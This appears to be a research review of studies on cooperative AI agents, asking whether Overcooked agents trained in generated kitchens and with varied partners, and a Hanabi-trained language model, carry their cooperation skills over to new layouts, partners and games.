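The kitchens in this experiment were new, but not very different from those in training. They had the same walls, and the generator rejected a kitchen only if all its objects were in the same places as in a standard layout, so moving one pile of plates could make a kitchen count as new.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a harder test in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. Agents train in generated kitchens whose walls are not copied from the test kitchens. They are then tested in the five standard layouts and 32 others, many of which are mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple square kitchen.

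The best agents were trained in kitchens designed by a second network, which learned what to build as the agents improved. They averaged 13.1 points on the standard layouts when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 216.8 for agents trained directly on those layouts. If an untrained agent scores about 0, training in the designed kitchens produced only 6% of the improvement that direct training did. Scores also varied widely between mirrored and rotated versions of the same kitchen, even though the same strategy works in all of them. With unfamiliar partners, the agents often did only slightly better than an agent moving at random.

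This result leaves open whether training in varied kitchens can work. About a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to complete, and the agents trained for only about 400 million steps. Better kitchens and longer training might have produced much more transfer.

But in a later version of the paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained the CEC agents and tested them in the 32 extra kitchens, where the agents averaged 0.46 points. A soup is worth 20 points, so this is about one soup every 43 games. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and CEC might do better with adjustments. Still, the contrast with 130.5 points on the standard layouts suggests that CEC's transfer depended heavily on familiar walls.

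An agent trained in only one kitchen can fail in a very similar one. Jing and colleagues trained agents in a kitchen called Cramped Up and tested them in Cramped Down, which has a similar shape but requires the cooks to take different roles. When the most capable scripted bots were paired with an agent that moved at random, the team scored 17.9. When they were paired with the trained agents, the teams scored 3.3 and 2.3, depending on the training method. The trained agents probably did worse than the random one because they got in the bots' way.

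Researchers have since reported better results on unseen layouts. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes an agent trained on kitchens selected from 6,000 generated ones. With a partner that imitated people, the agent outscored the comparison methods on all five unseen test layouts. The other main advance has been to vary the partners and the kitchens together.

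### Varying the partners as well

Jha and colleagues had also combined CEC with E3T, so that half of the training partner's moves were random. The average score on the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suggest that random partners in constantly changing kitchens made learning too hard without a larger network and more training.

A few months later, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*. Their method creates each training partner by mixing the agent's own policy with random moves, in proportions that vary by partner. Some partners also have a bias, such as a tendency to move left. The agent plays several games with each partner, and the method selects the partners with whom the agent's scores vary most.

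If the agent always scores 0 with a partner, or always scores 100, the variance is 0 and the agent probably has little to learn from that partner. If it scores 0 in half the games and 100 in the rest, the variance is 2,500. When the method also selects kitchens, it divides the variance by the square of the average score, which gives 2,500/50² = 1. A kitchen in which the agent scores 0 or 20 equally often also gets 100/10² = 1. This stops kitchens with high scores from dominating the selection.

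These are the average scores with unfamiliar partners in three standard layouts. The agents in the first three rows had not trained in those kitchens:

| Training | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random kitchens, copies of itself (CEC) | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| Random kitchens, random choice of partners | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 |
| Selected kitchens and partners | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 |
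| The test kitchen itself, selected partners | 108.1 | 69.2 | 48.7 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment in which agents received slightly different information about the kitchen, so it is only a rough guide to what direct training can achieve. The agents trained on selected kitchens and partners reached about 90% of that level in Cramped Room and 87% in Coordination Ring, but only 35% in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone. One explanation is that cooking skills transferred better than cooperation skills. Another is that random kitchens rarely divide the cooks in this way, so the agents had little relevant practice.

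The first two rows show that varied partners more than doubled CEC's score in two of the three kitchens. Partners that made half their moves at random also helped in those two kitchens, although the same proportion of random moves had led to very poor results in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

The choice of test partners may explain much of this disagreement. Jha and colleagues paired their agents with agents from other runs of the same method. Ruhdorfer and colleagues used a mixed pool that included bots that do only part of the job, move at random or stand still. Practice with erratic partners prepares agents well for that pool. The two studies also generated their kitchens differently, so settling the question would require an experiment that changes only the partner pool.

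Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested their partner-selection method with 12 people, and it scored higher than three other methods. But the agents had trained in the same kitchens where they played with the participants, so the study did not test transfer to new layouts.

#### Trained partners in varied kitchens

Zhang and colleagues write that nobody had successfully combined varied partners with varied kitchens, which overlooks these results. Their own method, cross-environment co-play (CECP), replaces random moves with trained partners:

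1. They train six partners by self-play, each across many generated kitchens, and save early, middle and late versions of each.
2. They train a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The partners no longer learn.
3. During this training, the new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next move. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, for example, the prediction should include that onion.

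The first test used Cooperative Foraging, a game in which two agents must reach the same one of two squares and stay there. It covered every combination of familiar and new square positions with familiar and new partners, to show which change causes a failure. Every method did well when both the positions and the partners were familiar. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the squares moved. CEC handled the new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

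This is good evidence that varied layouts alone don't stop agents from forming private conventions. Two CEC agents can each find both squares and still go to different ones if they have learned different ways of choosing.

In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard layouts, even though it hadn't trained on them and the agents trained with varied partners in one kitchen had. It also beat CEC on 100 other generated kitchens. CECP came first in the tests with people described earlier, but those tests left out E3T, the specialist method that beat CEC when Jha and colleagues tested both with people. The human results therefore don't show whether CECP can beat the best agent trained for a particular kitchen.

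It's also unclear how much of CECP's improvement over CEC came from varied partners. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's cross-play scores, so part of the improvement may come from prediction. CECP also uses more computation. Its six partners and final agent each train for 3 billion steps, or 21 billion in total, compared with 3 billion for a single CEC agent. A fairer comparison would give CEC the prediction task and the same total training.

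CECP's lead over the single-kitchen methods more likely comes from its varied kitchens and prediction task than from more varied partners. Its partners had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.299, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for the most varied pool.

Zhang and colleagues also found direct evidence that CECP agents adjust to their partners in kitchens they haven't trained in. In one situation on Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually uses the nearer pot, apparently relying on its partner to help fill the pots. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the fuller pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. On all five standard layouts, the agents' choices in the same situation depended on their partner's skill more than chance would explain,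 which wouldn't happen if they had only learned to cook.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of generator as the CEC study, so their test kitchens had the same limitation. They also trained separate agents for foraging and for Overcooked, so their results show that the method works in two games, but not that skill in one transfers to the other.

### From Hanabi to a different game

Unlike such agents, language models can easily move between games, and Ramesh and colleagues used one to test whether training on Hanabi helps in a different game.

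In the main Hanabi tests, models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 out of 25, and the others below 10. The best models usually scored lower when there were more players. These results cover only one game, so they aren't evidence of transfer.

The training experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters that initially scored about 4.8 in Hanabi. It was trained by reinforcement learning on about 6,000 positions from games played by OpenAI's o3. A language model had rated every possible move in each position, and Qwen3-4B received a higher reward for choosing higher-rated moves. Training raised its score to about 12.3. When it had to keep its own notes on what each card could be, training raised its score from about 1.7 to 8.3.

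The researchers then gave the original and trained models four tests that had nothing to do with Hanabi. The table gives the percentage of games won or questions answered correctly:

| Test | Original model | Trained on Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| Group guessing game, second run | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| Questions about events in a long text | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Questions about events in a much longer text | 37.2 | 43.6 |
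| Following precise instructions | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 48.7 | 50.0 |

In the group guessing game, ten copies of a model each name a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and they have 50 rounds to find the target.

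The trained model's win rate was 12 percentage points higher in the first run and 11 points higher in the second. Each run had 200 games, so the standard error of each difference is about 4.7 points. Luck in the games is unlikely to explain the improvement. But both runs used the same trained model, so they don't show whether repeating the training on Hanabi would have the same effect.

#### Did the model learn to cooperate?

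The guessing game does require some coordination. If the target is 437 and all ten players say 43, the total is 430, which is too low. If they all then say 44, the total is 440, which is too high. Ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 437 only if some players change their number and others don't. A model that had learned to allow for its teammates' reactions would have an advantage.

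A model could also improve without learning anything about teammates, by remembering earlier feedback better or making smaller adjustments. Since language models' answers usually vary a little, ten careful players could then reach the target by chance.

The other tests give some support to the memory explanation. The trained model scored 6.4 points higher on questions about very long texts, a task that involves no teammates. Keeping track of cards in Hanabi may have taught it to keep track of events in general. Better instruction following is a less likely explanation, because its score on that test rose by only 0.6 points, well within the reported error. But the tests have different scales, so a 6.4-point gain on one can't be subtracted from a 12-point gain on another.

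Ramesh and colleagues take the guessing result as a sign that cooperative ability generalises. The result is evidence that training on Hanabi can help in another cooperative game, but it doesn't show that cooperation is the reason. They didn't train a copy of the model on a one-player task with the same kind of move ratings, which would have shown how much improvement comes from this kind of training in general. They also didn't train a copy directly on the guessing game, so there is no way to calculate what share of the gain from direct training Hanabi training provides.

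The test also included only one new cooperative game, and every player was a copy of the same model. It therefore tested new games with familiar partners, while the Overcooked studies tested new partners in new versions of a familiar game. Neither shows how well agents cooperate when both the game and the partners are new.

A small additional test would make the guessing result much easier to interpret. A single player could search for the hidden number with the same feedback, first using the original model and then the trained one. If Hanabi training helps the single player as much as it helps groups, the model has probably become better at searching or remembering. If it helps only groups, and the players' guesses also complement each other better, the case for cooperative transfer would be much stronger. Adding a few players that run on other models would then show whether the improvement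 holds with unfamiliar partners.
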